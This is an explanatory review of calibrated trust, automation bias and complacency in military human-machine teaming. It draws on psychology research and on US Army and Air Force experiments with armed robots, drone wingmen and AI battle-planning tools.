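# Calibrated trust and automation bias in military human-machine teaming

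## What calibrated trust means and how it is measured

Armed forces increasingly give soldiers, pilots and commanders decision-support systems, which recommend or rank options but leave the decision to a person. In air defence, such a system may track an approaching aircraft and label it hostile. An operator then has seconds to accept or reject the label, and rarely has time to check it by other means. An operator who rejects a correct label may let an attacker through, and one who accepts a wrong label may shoot down a friendly or civilian aircraft. This operator would be best served by what researchers call calibrated trust, which is trust that matches what the system can do in the situation at hand, so that the operator relies on it when it is likely to be right and not otherwise.

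Military writers discuss this problem as part of human-machine teaming, their term for organising people and automated systems to share a task. The research is older than today's AI, and much of the early work concerned autopilots, alarms and industrial controllers. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that later work commonly takes as its starting point, opens with examples of too much and too little trust. Pilots failed to take over while an autopilot crashed their Airbus A320, and paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Much current interest is in whether operators make better decisions when a system reports its own uncertainty with each recommendation. Answering that question requires defining "trust" carefully, because people have used the word for a belief, an attitude, an intention and an action.

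### Trust, reliance and their mismatches

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Both conditions are necessary, because an operator who could verify every label without time or effort, or who would lose nothing by a mistake, would not need to trust the system. Reliance is the observable behaviour of accepting a system's output or leaving a task to it.

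Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, which are separate links in a chain they take from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often don't. An operator may trust an automatic mode and mean to use it, yet have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Other scholars define trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which makes it an intention, and some define it by the resulting behaviour. Lee and See object that these definitions mix trust up with everything else that drives behaviour, such as workload and the operator's confidence in their own skill.

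Calibration, in their account, is the correspondence between a person's trust and the automation's capabilities. Trust that exceeds those capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. They add two further properties that tend to drop out of military discussions. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability: an operator whose trust barely moves when a system's accuracy falls from 95 to 60 per cent has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to the particular function in use and to the particular moment. Suppose a classifier identifies aircraft well over open sea and badly in heavy jamming. An operator who trusts it equally in both settings may have the right level of trust on average and the wrong level nearly all the time. (Confidence calibration, which is a property of the machine's own probability estimates, is a different thing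 from any of these.)

The usual terms for inappropriate reliance on automation come from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 distinguished misuse (overreliance) from disuse (neglect or underuse). Misuse and disuse are behaviours, which can result from the attitudes of overtrust and distrust respectively.

A bad outcome does not prove misuse either. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the Army Research Laboratory, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) define misuse and disuse by what a rational decision maker would do. Misuse is relying on an aid when ignoring it would bring the better result, and disuse is ignoring an aid when relying on it would. Someone whose own judgement is right 70 per cent of the time and who defers to an aid that is right 95 per cent of the time will sometimes follow it into an error, but the deference was still sound if they had no way of identifying those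 cases in advance.

Automation bias is one source of misuse. Dzindolet and colleagues take the term from the psychologists Mosier and Skitka, who described people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". That is, people follow the system more than its accuracy warrants instead of checking for themselves.

### Four outcomes of a recommendation

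An operator can follow or reject a recommendation that is either correct or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes, two of which are errors. Acting on a wrong recommendation is a commission error. Dzindolet and colleagues begin their report with a fatal example from 1995. The crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757 descending towards Cali, Colombia, picked the first navigation beacon on the flight computer's list, which was the one at Bogotá, and the aircraft turned off course and hit a mountain. Rejecting a correct recommendation is the opposite error. Psychologists call a tendency to do this algorithm aversion, particularly when people know that the advice is better than the alternative.

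An omission error occurs when the operator fails to act because the automation gave no alert. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* made this kind of mistake when their automated navigation system malfunctioned and they let the ship drift off course for many hours until it ran aground. A study that counts only responses to recommendations will miss such errors, so researchers also need to know what happened when the system gave no alert.

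A hypothetical friend-or-foe task shows how the four outcomes combine. The system labels 100 aircraft as friendly or hostile and gets 80 right. Because there are only two possible labels, an operator who rejects a wrong one ends up with the correct one.

| | Label right (80 cases) | Label wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Operator follows | Correct decision: A 76, B 60 | Commission error: A 14, B 4 |
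| Operator rejects | Good advice lost: A 4, B 20 | Correct decision: A 6, B 16 |

Operator A follows 14 of the 20 wrong labels, a commission error rate of 70 per cent, which looks like clear automation bias. Operator B follows only 4, or 20 per cent. But A makes 82 correct decisions and B makes 76, because B also rejects a quarter of the correct labels. A researcher who reported only commission errors would wrongly rank B above A, and a commander who used that rate to choose between training courses would make the same mistake.

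In general, if *p* is the share of recommendations that are right, *h* the share of right ones that the operator follows and *f* the share of wrong ones that the operator follows, then the share of correct decisions is *p·h* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*). Operators do better than they would by always obeying the system only if they reject more wrong recommendations than right ones. A rejects 6 wrong and 4 right, and so beats the system's own score of 80. B rejects 16 wrong and 20 right, and would have done better to accept everything. Improving on the system becomes harder as it gets more accurate. If 95 of 100 labels are right, there are only five errors to catch, and an operator who rejects five right labels can at best match the system's score.

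The count treats all mistakes as equally serious, which they may not be in military use. A makes ten more commission errors than B but loses sixteen fewer good recommendations, so B is the better operator if following a wrong label does more than 1.6 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The count also leaves out how well the person does alone. If A would have got 85 right without the system, then the system made A worse, even though the pair beat the machine. Showing complementarity, which means the pair does better than either the person or the machine alone, therefore requires measuring each of them separately.

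The same problem appears in an experiment described by Dzindolet and colleagues. Participants viewed about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, each for roughly three quarters of a second, and judged whether there was a soldier in the picture, in varying degrees of camouflage. About half the slides had one. Before answering, participants saw the verdict of an automated detector that was right 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on their group. The probability of error was 0.27 when the aid was wrong and 0.13 when it was right, and the researchers concluded that people given the verdict first were more prone to misuse than to disuse. That is fair as a statement about rates, but a good aid is seldom wrong, so most errors can still come from overruling it. With a 90 per cent aid, the same rates would yield about 3 errors per hundred slides from following it and about 12 from overruling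 it. This calculation is rough because it treats the rates, which come from a signal-detection analysis, as simple proportions.

Matching trust to a system's average accuracy is also a poor strategy. A third operator might know that the system is right 80 per cent of the time and so follow 80 per cent of its labels, chosen at random. Out of 100 labels, this operator would on average accept 64 right ones and reject 4 wrong ones, making 68 correct decisions, far fewer than B or an operator who follows every label. Operators do better when they know which labels to doubt, which is the appeal of a confidence report, the machine's estimate of how likely it is to be right in a given case.

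### Questionnaires, behaviour and bodily signals

Trust is an attitude, so researchers cannot observe it directly and have to infer it. In their review *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) catalogued about thirty measures and sorted them into self-report, behavioural and physiological kinds.

In self-report, researchers measure trust by asking people about it. The most used published instrument is a twelve-item checklist from 2000 by Jian and colleagues, which includes items on whether the system seems deceptive and whether it seems reliable. Critics have found it less sensitive than some alternatives and biased towards positive answers. Kohn and colleagues found that researchers more commonly write their own questions, often a single item on how much the person trusts the system, which makes results hard to compare. Questionnaires also interrupt the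 task or, if given afterwards, depend on memory. An older design by Lee and Moray deserves wider use. They asked operators both how much they trusted the automation and how confident they were in doing the job by hand, on the theory that people hand over control when their trust exceeds their confidence.

Behavioural measures record whether people accept the system's advice, delegate to it, double-check it or take over from it. Many researchers split this behaviour into compliance, which is acting on an alert or recommendation, and reliance in a narrow sense, which is taking no action when the system raises no alert. Reliance in the wider sense covers both. The split is useful because the two can fail separately, compliance through commission errors and narrow reliance through omission errors.

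Timing measures need similar care. A quick decision to accept advice suggests trust, but so does a slow reaction to an event the automation should have handled, because it suggests the operator had stopped watching. Agreement with the system does not necessarily show trust either, since an operator who accepts a hostile label may already have thought the aircraft was hostile. Some experimenters therefore have people make a judgment before seeing the system's advice, then count only the cases where the two differ.

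Researchers also try to infer trust from physiological signals, including eye movements, skin conductance, heart rate and brain activity. Eye tracking has the clearest rationale, because people who distrust a system look at it more often. Kohn and colleagues advise against using skin conductance or heart-rate variability as a primary measure until researchers have validated them further.

Measuring trust from brain signals is still exploratory. In *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, a Sandia National Laboratories study, Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity of participants watching a simulated algorithm make mistakes. The team expected an early error signal to vary with the kind of error the algorithm made, but it did not. A later signal was larger when the algorithm that erred was 90 per cent reliable than when it was 60 per cent reliable, and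 in one condition it was smaller in people who reported more trust. An earlier study by de Visser and colleagues had found that a neighbouring signal was larger in people who trusted more. Such recordings are not yet a sound basis for judging an operator's trust. The Sandia participants also only watched the algorithm, so the experiment could not show whether any signal predicts a decision.

### Why reported trust and reliance come apart

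The choice of measure matters because trust ratings and behaviour are only loosely related. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that correlated trust with dependence, their word for reliance. They found that the average correlation across people was quite low, so people who trust automation more do not necessarily rely on it more. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* is less negative, describing a generally positive relation whose strength varies widely. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites one experiment that found a strong link and another, in which people answered comprehension questions with help from a chatbot, that found a gap between trust and reliance wide enough for its researchers to coin the phrase "trust reliance paradox".

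Several mechanisms could produce the gap between trust and reliance. A busy operator may rely heavily on a system they distrust because they have no attention to spare. High stakes can push people back to their own judgement, whatever they think of the machine. Confidence in one's own skill also matters, though how much is unclear. In a second set of experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, participants judged the Fort Sill slides before seeing the detector's answer, and later chose whether a small reward should depend on their own decisions or on the detector's. Of those who had learned that the detector was far more accurate, 81 per cent still chose their own. In one of the experiments, only 23 per cent of participants justified their disuse by saying that they trusted the detector less than themselves. People's stated reasons are weak evidence about causes, but a trust questionnaire would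 probably have missed much of why participants rejected the detector.

*Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, an Army Research Laboratory position paper by Marusich, Files and colleagues, draws on studies in which trust at one moment strongly predicts trust at the next, and failures change it more than successes do. Trust can therefore lag well behind a change in the system. The paper also cites evidence that trust ratings and behaviour respond differently to such changes. A single questionnaire at the end of an exercise would reduce all of this to one number, which is a serious limitation if enemy jamming changed the system's accuracy halfway through.

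Defence researchers have been slow to study trust. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found the word "trust" in the descriptions of only 18 of 789 Pentagon research components on autonomy and 11 of 287 on AI. One reason it gives is that trust seems hard to define and harder to measure, so developers work on making systems transparent and reliable instead. The Pentagon now has a centre for measuring trust, but better measures of trust alone would not show whether people make good decisions.

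If a new display raises operators' average trust rating from four to five on a seven-point scale, they might follow more of the right recommendations, more of the wrong ones, both, or neither. A drop in ratings is just as ambiguous. In the friend-or-foe example, an operator who moves from B's habits to A's makes six more correct decisions, but loses two of those six by then accepting every recommendation, so more trust improves decisions only up to a point. To show that decisions improved, a study has to record the system's recommendation, the operator's decision and the truth in each case, including cases where the system made no recommendation. It also needs a comparison group working without the new display, and ideally a measure of how well the same people do with no system at all.

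## How the Army and Air Force plan to team people with machines

The US Army and Air Force use the term human-machine teaming for two kinds of work. A soldier or pilot may direct machines that move and shoot, such as armed robots or drones that fly alongside a fighter jet. A staff officer may work with software that only proposes plans. In *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (2023), the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, urged the Pentagon to use the term for both, because most interactions between people and military AI involve software that is not part of a physical machine.

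People can discover a machine's errors more easily in some kinds of work than in others. A pilot who doubts a drone's identification of an enemy radar can look at the sensor readings, and may soon learn whether the radar was real. A staff officer who doubts a plan may never learn whether another would have worked better. Air Force leaders promise that a person will always make the final decision, and Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate" human judgement over the use of force. Neither commitment specifies how many machines or options one person has to judge or how long they have, or ensures that they trust the system to the right degree.

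### Soldiers and armed robots

The Army plans to create mixed units of soldiers, ground robots and drones, which it calls human-machine integrated formations. Commanders would send the machines ahead to scout or draw fire, so soldiers are not the first to meet the enemy. Soldiers tested this in 2024 at Project Convergence, the Army's series of large experiments in linking sensors, weapons and headquarters.

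*Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a table-top wargame in which 13 soldiers led by a retired general planned an attack, first without robots, then with equipment the Army might have in 2030, including four armed four-legged robots and five lethal drones, and with a 2040 set that had eight robots and ten drones. The paper does not give the number of machines each soldier would control. That number matters because a soldier who supervises several robots can check each one less often, and under fire may have only seconds to do it. The researchers' survey topics included whether a robot could carry out kill orders without micromanagement, which suggests that a person would give the order and leave the robot some freedom in carrying it out.

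The researchers work for the Army's Armaments Center, and their study is part of the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation, or CaTE. The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense set up CaTE in 2023 to find ways of assuring that AI systems are trustworthy before units receive them. The Pentagon's 2022 strategy for responsible AI already had a tenet on "warfighter trust", which calls for building trust through training and a testing framework that includes real-time monitoring, user feedback and "algorithm confidence metrics". The tenet requires that troops trust AI and that the AI deserve it, but it does not call for calibration, in which trust varies with the conditions.

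Mezzacappa and colleagues collected data from 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at six events, though an abstract by Mezzacappa and colleagues puts the number at over 80. Besides the wargame, the events included demonstrations of drones dropping munitions, a virtual battlefield, three weeks of mock battles, an exercise in which engineers connected new equipment to a common network, and live firing. The researchers also put recorders and body cameras on soldiers to see how trust shows in what soldiers do and say, as well as in their answers.

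They wrote their own questionnaire because researchers had tested the existing ones mainly on civilians or on young troops with little field experience. An officer and a senior sergeant with West Point connections advised them. Soldiers had to choose between the AI and a "battle buddy", the comrade a soldier relies on, for tasks such as staying concealed, giving covering fire, guarding a flank and avoiding friendly fire. They answered some questions on a scale from one to five and others with true or false or a few words of explanation.

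The questionnaire did not work well. The team ran a factor analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer alike, on responses from three of the events, which had 67 participants in total. One group of questions concerned whether the machine follows the mission plan and functions properly, another whether it is negligent or dangerous, and the last how it compares with a soldier. The results for the last group were puzzling, because questions worded in favour of trust counted against it. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version may not be a clear measure of trust, and partly blamed confusing questions that asked two things at once. Sixty-seven people is also a small sample for this method. The battle-buddy comparison is another problem, because a soldier could reasonably prefer a good comrade to a robot and still rely on the robot when no comrade is available.

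The live firing might have taught the researchers more about calibration. They assigned 18 soldiers to three groups, and each group's drone was meant to perform with a different level of success. Well-calibrated trust should have differed between the groups. But the event ended when all three drones broke. The armed four-legged robot also malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers assigned to it zeroed its weapon and completed a round of practice. Soldiers filled in questionnaires before and after training and again after using the machines. The team was still processing its data, and the paper reports no trust scores from this or any other event, so readers cannot tell whether trust fell when the machines failed.

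### Pilots directing drones

The Air Force's equivalent of the robot formation is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed aircraft that flies with crewed fighters and carries out general orders without detailed steering. The Atlantic Council describes the "loyal wingman" idea behind it as one pilot tasking a handful of fairly cheap drones, which could fly ahead to scout, jam, strike or draw enemy fire. In a July 2025 test, pilots managed XQ-58A Valkyrie drones in simulated combat alongside crewed fighters, according to Aerospace America, an engineering society's magazine. In April 2025, the Air Force published Doctrine Note 25-1, *Artificial Intelligence*, which made human-machine teaming its general approach to using AI, to increase what airmen can do.

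Checking whether a pilot's trust matches what the drones can do requires measuring that trust. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, worked on this in Air Combat Evolution, a programme on AI that can fight other aircraft at close range. Decisions in a dogfight come too fast for a person to approve each one, so the pilot mainly decides whether to leave the AI in control. *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) cites the programme as an example of measuring trust objectively and in real time. The programme used pilots' interactions with the AI's interface and recordings of where they looked. Gaze can show distrust without a mid-flight questionnaire, but it is ambiguous, because a pilot may also look at a display that is useful.

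An experiment by Scielzo and Lin, of the simulation company CAE USA, shows what directing these drones could involve. Fourteen military pilots, with about 1,600 flying hours each on average, and 14 people with little or no flying experience took turns in an F-16 simulator. Each directed four drones through a tablet in the cockpit while attacking enemy air defences. A mission lasted at most 15 minutes and contained five radar contacts, each a real target or a decoy, so participants had about three minutes per contact while also flying the aircraft. The drones' combined sensors gave each contact a confidence score from 0 to 100 per cent. Under the rules, a score above 80 was a recommendation to attack, but participants made the decision and could check the score against the individual drones' readings.

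An experimenter controlled whether each score was right or misleading. In one mission the system was right about all five contacts, in another it was wrong about all of them, and in the remaining two it changed partway through. Participants rated their trust on a five-point scale as they flew. The average was 3.82 in the missions with mostly good advice and 2.37 in those with mostly bad advice. They also followed more recommendations and identified more contacts correctly when the advice was good. It is encouraging that trust and behaviour generally tracked the system's accuracy, but participants received a report after every decision on whether the contact had been real, and a pilot in combat often would not get one.

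Scielzo and Lin also found that the accuracy of the first few recommendations set participants' trust for the rest of a mission, and that later changes in accuracy made little difference. That would be dangerous if it held in combat, since a pilot who saw good scores early might keep trusting them after enemy jamming began. However, the finding needs to be replicated because the paper's table and text disagree about which mission had which pattern of good and bad advice. The experiment also did not test whether the score helped anyone, since every participant always had one.

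The team also tried to measure trust through physiological signals, but the simulator's metal shell interfered with the wireless wristbands and procedural mistakes lost more data, so only pilots' heart rates were usable. These differed slightly around the moments when participants learned whether they had been right. The result is weak, and the equipment would probably not work any better in a real cockpit.

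Training for this role is at an early stage. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Fight's On!* (2025) lists adding the drones and their controls to its fighter simulators as an immediate goal, so that pilots can practise directing an uncrewed aircraft while flying their own. Scielzo and Lin write that training for human-machine teams still lacks defined competencies and proficiency requirements. Pilots therefore have no set standard of calibrated trust to meet, and calibrated trust in these drones is still only hoped for.

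### Battle managers and planning software

The Air Force has published more results on software that helps air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a control station. It runs two-week experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Companies and Air Force programmers each build a tool for a narrow part of the job, and battle managers try the tools in a simulated fight at an unclassified site in Las Vegas. The organisers include the 805th Combat Training Squadron and a team working on the Advanced Battle Management System, the service's effort to connect its sensors, weapons and commanders.

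Col. John Ohlund, who directs that team, has distinguished two roles for the battle manager, according to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*. A human in the loop takes part in creating the decision. For a human on the loop, the computer makes, sorts and ranks all the recommendations and leaves the person to "just make some final decisions". (Elsewhere, "on the loop" usually means that the machine acts unless a person stops it.) In both of Ohlund's roles a person decides, but the person on the loop sees only what the software recommends.

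At the first DASH in April 2025, US and Canadian battle managers ran a combat scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). This allowed a real comparison with unaided work, but the unaided run came first, so some of the later gain may have come from practice. Six companies and one Air Force team built tools for a second event that summer, which again compared people alone with people using software (Henley, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*). British operators joined a third event in September (Henley, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*).

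In a May 2026 experiment called MASH, the Air Force linked three tools from different developers into one sequence. The software identified objects, matched weapons or other capabilities to them, and drafted courses of action, which are outline plans for a commander to choose from. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes Ohlund as saying that analysis was still under way but that early trends resembled the previous successes. Another DASH followed in July, with a Space Force member leading the crew.

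| Event | The software's task | Reported speed | Reported quality | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Work out which actions are possible, permissible and desirable | Teams decided seven times faster | Three times as many valid solutions; errors on a par with people's | Henley |
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Choose a weapon for each target | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | Accuracy on a par with people's; 70% valid in one case | Henley |
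| DASH 3, September 2025 | Draft courses of action | Under one minute, against about 19 minutes for people | Best tool 97% viable and valid, against 48% for people | Henley |
| MASH, May 2026 | Three linked tasks | One captain's team did five or six taskings in the time of one | No figures | DefenseScoop |

The speed figures mostly measure how fast software writes plans. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude told reporters that in DASH 2 staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025) calculates this as a 400-fold difference. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that Ohlund put the gain at 16-fold. Someone still has to read the plans, and two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about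 20 problems in an hour. A person checking all of one tool's solutions in that time would have less than 0.6 seconds for each.

The tools ranked their solutions, so a battle manager could look at only the top few. If the best option is fortieth on the list, an operator who does this never sees it, and a count of accepted and rejected recommendations would not record the omission. The published validity figures do not separate the top-ranked options from the rest.

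Claude also said that some of the plans in DASH 2 were not viable. The errors were subtle, such as failing to account for the kind of sensor needed in particular weather. Operators will find such mistakes harder to catch than absurd ones, and the time pressure that makes the software attractive also gives them less time to check. Claude concluded that people would have to check the plans "for the foreseeable future". He expected the error rate to fall, since developers had only two weeks to write the software.

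In DASH 3, 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48 per cent of people's. The Air Force did the scoring itself, and Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately taken the participants outside their normal training, giving them an hour to solve problems that mixed air, space, sea and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but people forgot details under stress. The company with the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated all the written guidance so that its software could use them. No tool was ready for operational use.

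The comparison is also lopsided because the Air Force set the best of seven teams' tools against the typical performance of people. A fair comparison would match the best tool with the best human crew, or the average tool with typical human performance, but the Air Force has not published the average tool's score. The result also cannot show that developers have fixed the kind of error Claude described, because the DASH 3 simulation did not include weather. Staff introduced its effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed.

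The most important gap in these accounts is that none gives the share of wrong recommendations that operators caught, or of good ones that they rejected. The 97 and 48 per cent figures measure the machine and the people separately, not how well they do together. People who could produce a valid plan only half the time may also struggle to recognise a flawed one, although judging a plan is often easier than writing it. Rejecting a good plan does less harm here than rejecting a correct label in the friend-or-foe example, because the software can offer others within seconds. Operators could therefore be quite suspicious, if they had time. The Air Force may have the missing data, because its 711th Human Performance Wing recorded operators' performance and workload during DASH 2.

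Linking tools, as in MASH, makes such checks harder. If each of three tools were right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors were unrelated, all three would be right in only about 73 per cent of cases. The battle manager might see a well-made plan for dealing with something the first tool had misidentified, with nothing in the plan to reveal the mistake.

Official accounts of DASH treat growing trust as a good result in itself. Henley writes that operators arrived at DASH 3 sceptical and that their trust rose steadily. The most specific evidence is from 1st Lt. Ashley Nguyen, who called some outputs "about 80% solutions" and used them as a starting point. That sounds like sensible reliance, but rising trust would be a warning sign if it rose just as much for the weaker tools, and the accounts include no measurement that would show whether it did. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint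 C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that software at the July 2026 event gave operators and developers real-time feedback on how each trial went. Such feedback could help people learn when to rely on a tool, but the article mentions only measures of how the process ran and gives no sign that operators learned which recommendations had been wrong.

Plans for battle managers also treat calibrated trust more as a hope than a requirement. Often the aim is only that people be willing to use the software. Tucker (2026) reported in *Will airmen trust AI?* that getting leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions. Competition with adversaries adds pressure to use it. Barrett (2026) reported in *‘It’s not science fiction’* that experts are concerned about fast and reckless enemy agents that may operate with less oversight.

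### Cognitive fit in Army headquarters

The Army is building its own AI-supported planning system, Next Generation Command and Control, which joins separate sources of data into one continuously updated picture for commanders and their staffs. In his August 2026 commentary *From Reliability to Fit*, C. Anthony Pfaff, who directs a research department at the Army War College, argued that the usual way of deciding whether to trust such systems is inadequate. The commentary is his personal opinion and does not represent Army policy.

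Pfaff argues that reliability is a good standard for software that classifies objects. If a machine labels a vehicle as an enemy tank, someone can in principle check the label and retrain the machine if it was wrong. But nobody can know beforehand whether a plan or a prediction of enemy intent is right, and people may still disagree afterwards. A plan may fail despite being the best one available, or succeed even though it relied on a coincidence in the data. Pfaff borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, who call a problem with a right answer a puzzle and one without an objectively correct solution a mystery. More data helps with puzzles but cannot fully resolve a mystery.

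He also draws on an argument by the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues that people watch a system less closely the less often it fails, so AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable. If so, improving the model would not be enough, because people may get worse at catching the remaining errors as those errors become rarer.

Pfaff wants commanders to judge people, software and procedures as a single system by its "cognitive fit" with the situation. In each round of decisions, they would ask whether the system presents relevant information clearly and without demanding too much effort, whether its explanations are plausible in context, and whether it revises its picture in response to feedback. A decline in any of these over several rounds would suggest that the system's picture of the battlefield was becoming less accurate. Soldiers would spend less time assembling information and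 more time questioning the machine's interpretation of it. Pfaff compares this with how soldiers already judge a combat unit, by how well its parts work together in the current conditions.

*"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025), a paper on commanding soldier-machine partnerships, describes trust in teams of people and AI as more fragile than trust between people. One reason is that a commander can ask a human colleague to explain a recommendation or show the analysis behind it. This difference makes Pfaff's second question the hardest to answer in practice, because the staff would need to know why the software ranked one explanation above another.

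Pfaff's approach would also take time. Battle managers in DASH 3 had an hour, and the organisers pressed them for immediate answers, which left little room to challenge assumptions. Pfaff acknowledges that faster and better decisions often compete, and that speed is easier to measure. But he gives no way of measuring fit, and no test showing that headquarters using his questions made better decisions than those that didn't. His argument also creates a difficulty, because if a plan's outcome is weak evidence of its quality, feedback from outcomes is a poor guide to whether the system fits.

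He may draw the line between puzzles and mysteries too sharply. A forecast that an enemy brigade will attack by dawn is about the future, but the staff can check it the next morning, and with enough such forecasts they could learn how far to trust the next one. Many errors in a plan are also puzzles, like the sensor that did not suit the weather in DASH 2. A commander could use a machine's estimate of how likely a sensor is to work in fog, because the staff can compare such estimates with how the sensors perform. An 80 per cent score for being the best available plan would be much less useful, because the staff cannot fight the same battle again with the other plans.

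## Why operators rely too much or too little

Psychologists have spent more than thirty years studying why people follow automated aids into errors they could have caught, and why they ignore aids that would have helped them. Most experiments put students or airline pilots in front of simulated instruments, with no lives at stake. But the experimenter decides when the aid will be wrong, and can compare how people handle the same events with and without it, which is almost never possible after an accident.

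### Recommendations that replace checking

People who have an automated aid often stop looking at the information it summarises. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on work with Kathleen Mosier's group, describes a direct test of this with 80 students. Each student flew eight short simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. The student had to press a button when a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half the students also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

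The flights contained 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Skitka's team had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always right. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although checking the gauges or map would have exposed the mistakes. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

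The aid still improved overall performance. Students who used it responded correctly to about 11 more of the 88 routine events than students without it, and to about 6 fewer of the 12 events where it failed, for a net gain of about 5. If those rates held, the aid would do more harm than good only if it failed on more than about a fifth of all events. An evaluation that reported only the average would therefore have supported using the aid, without showing that it introduced errors that unaided students almost never made.

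People who follow a machine's wrong instruction when better evidence is in front of them may never look at the evidence, or they may look and give it less weight than the instruction. A study of airline pilots suggests that people can't always tell which of these they did. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots who were used to computerised cockpits fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" seeing cues that they would have expected but that had not been there. An operator who sincerely reports having checked a hostile label against the radar picture may therefore be wrong, so investigators need a record of what the operator looked at.

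How responsible people feel for the task also matters. In Skitka's experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the instruments made more errors of both kinds, and the correlation was particularly strong for following wrong instructions (0.66). Mosier and colleagues' attempt to make pilots feel accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only when they went back through the data, and careful pilots may both check more and feel more responsible.

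### Attention that moves away from a reliable machine

Operators can also miss a malfunction because they are busy with something else. Psychologists call this complacency when the operator watches the automation less closely than it needs. In their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. They found complacency in experts as well as novices, mainly when manual tasks competed with monitoring.

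One of the main experiments behind this view, by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh in 1993, used a simulated cockpit. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system watched the engine gauges, and they had to step in when it missed a fault. The system's accuracy stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others. Participants with the constant system caught about 33 per cent of its failures, compared with 82 per cent for those with the variable one. When monitoring was their only task, people caught nearly all the failures.

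*Automation Bias and Verification Complexity* (2017), a systematic review by Lyell and Coiera, likewise reports that aids with constant accuracy produce more bias errors than aids whose accuracy varies. The likely reason is that a variable aid keeps reminding people that it can fail. This is awkward for buyers of military software, who normally want consistency, and nobody should make a targeting aid erratic to keep its operators alert.

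An operator can miss a failure without being complacent. Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that someone who checks each instrument as often as it should be checked will still miss some faults, because nobody can look everywhere at once. On their view, operators are complacent only if they check less often than an ideal observer would. This seems right, and it is more troubling than the charge of complacency, because it implies that even sensible operators will let errors through.

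An operator could come to rely too much on an aid because its mistakes are rare and checking for them takes time. Suppose an aid makes one mistake in every 500 recommendations, and an operator handles 20 recommendations per shift. The operator will encounter a mistake about once every 25 shifts, and after 20 shifts about 45 per cent of such operators will not have encountered one. If checking a recommendation takes a minute, an operator who checks everything will spend more than eight hours for each mistake found.

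The operator's checks will also sometimes be wrong. Suppose they wrongly contradict the aid once in 100 cases. Over 500 recommendations, even a conscientious operator will disagree with the aid about six times, and the aid will be right about five of those times. After several such disagreements, many people would stop checking or stop believing their checks.

The calculation changes a lot if the operator knows where to look. Suppose a signal marked 25 of the 500 recommendations as doubtful, and the mistake was among them. Checking those would take 25 minutes, and when the operator's check contradicted the aid, the aid would be wrong about four times out of five. Urging operators to stay alert doesn't help in this way, because it doesn't show them which recommendations are more doubtful than the rest.

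Being out of practice makes recovery even harder. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it made people less aware of the situation and worse at taking over when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when the automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions.

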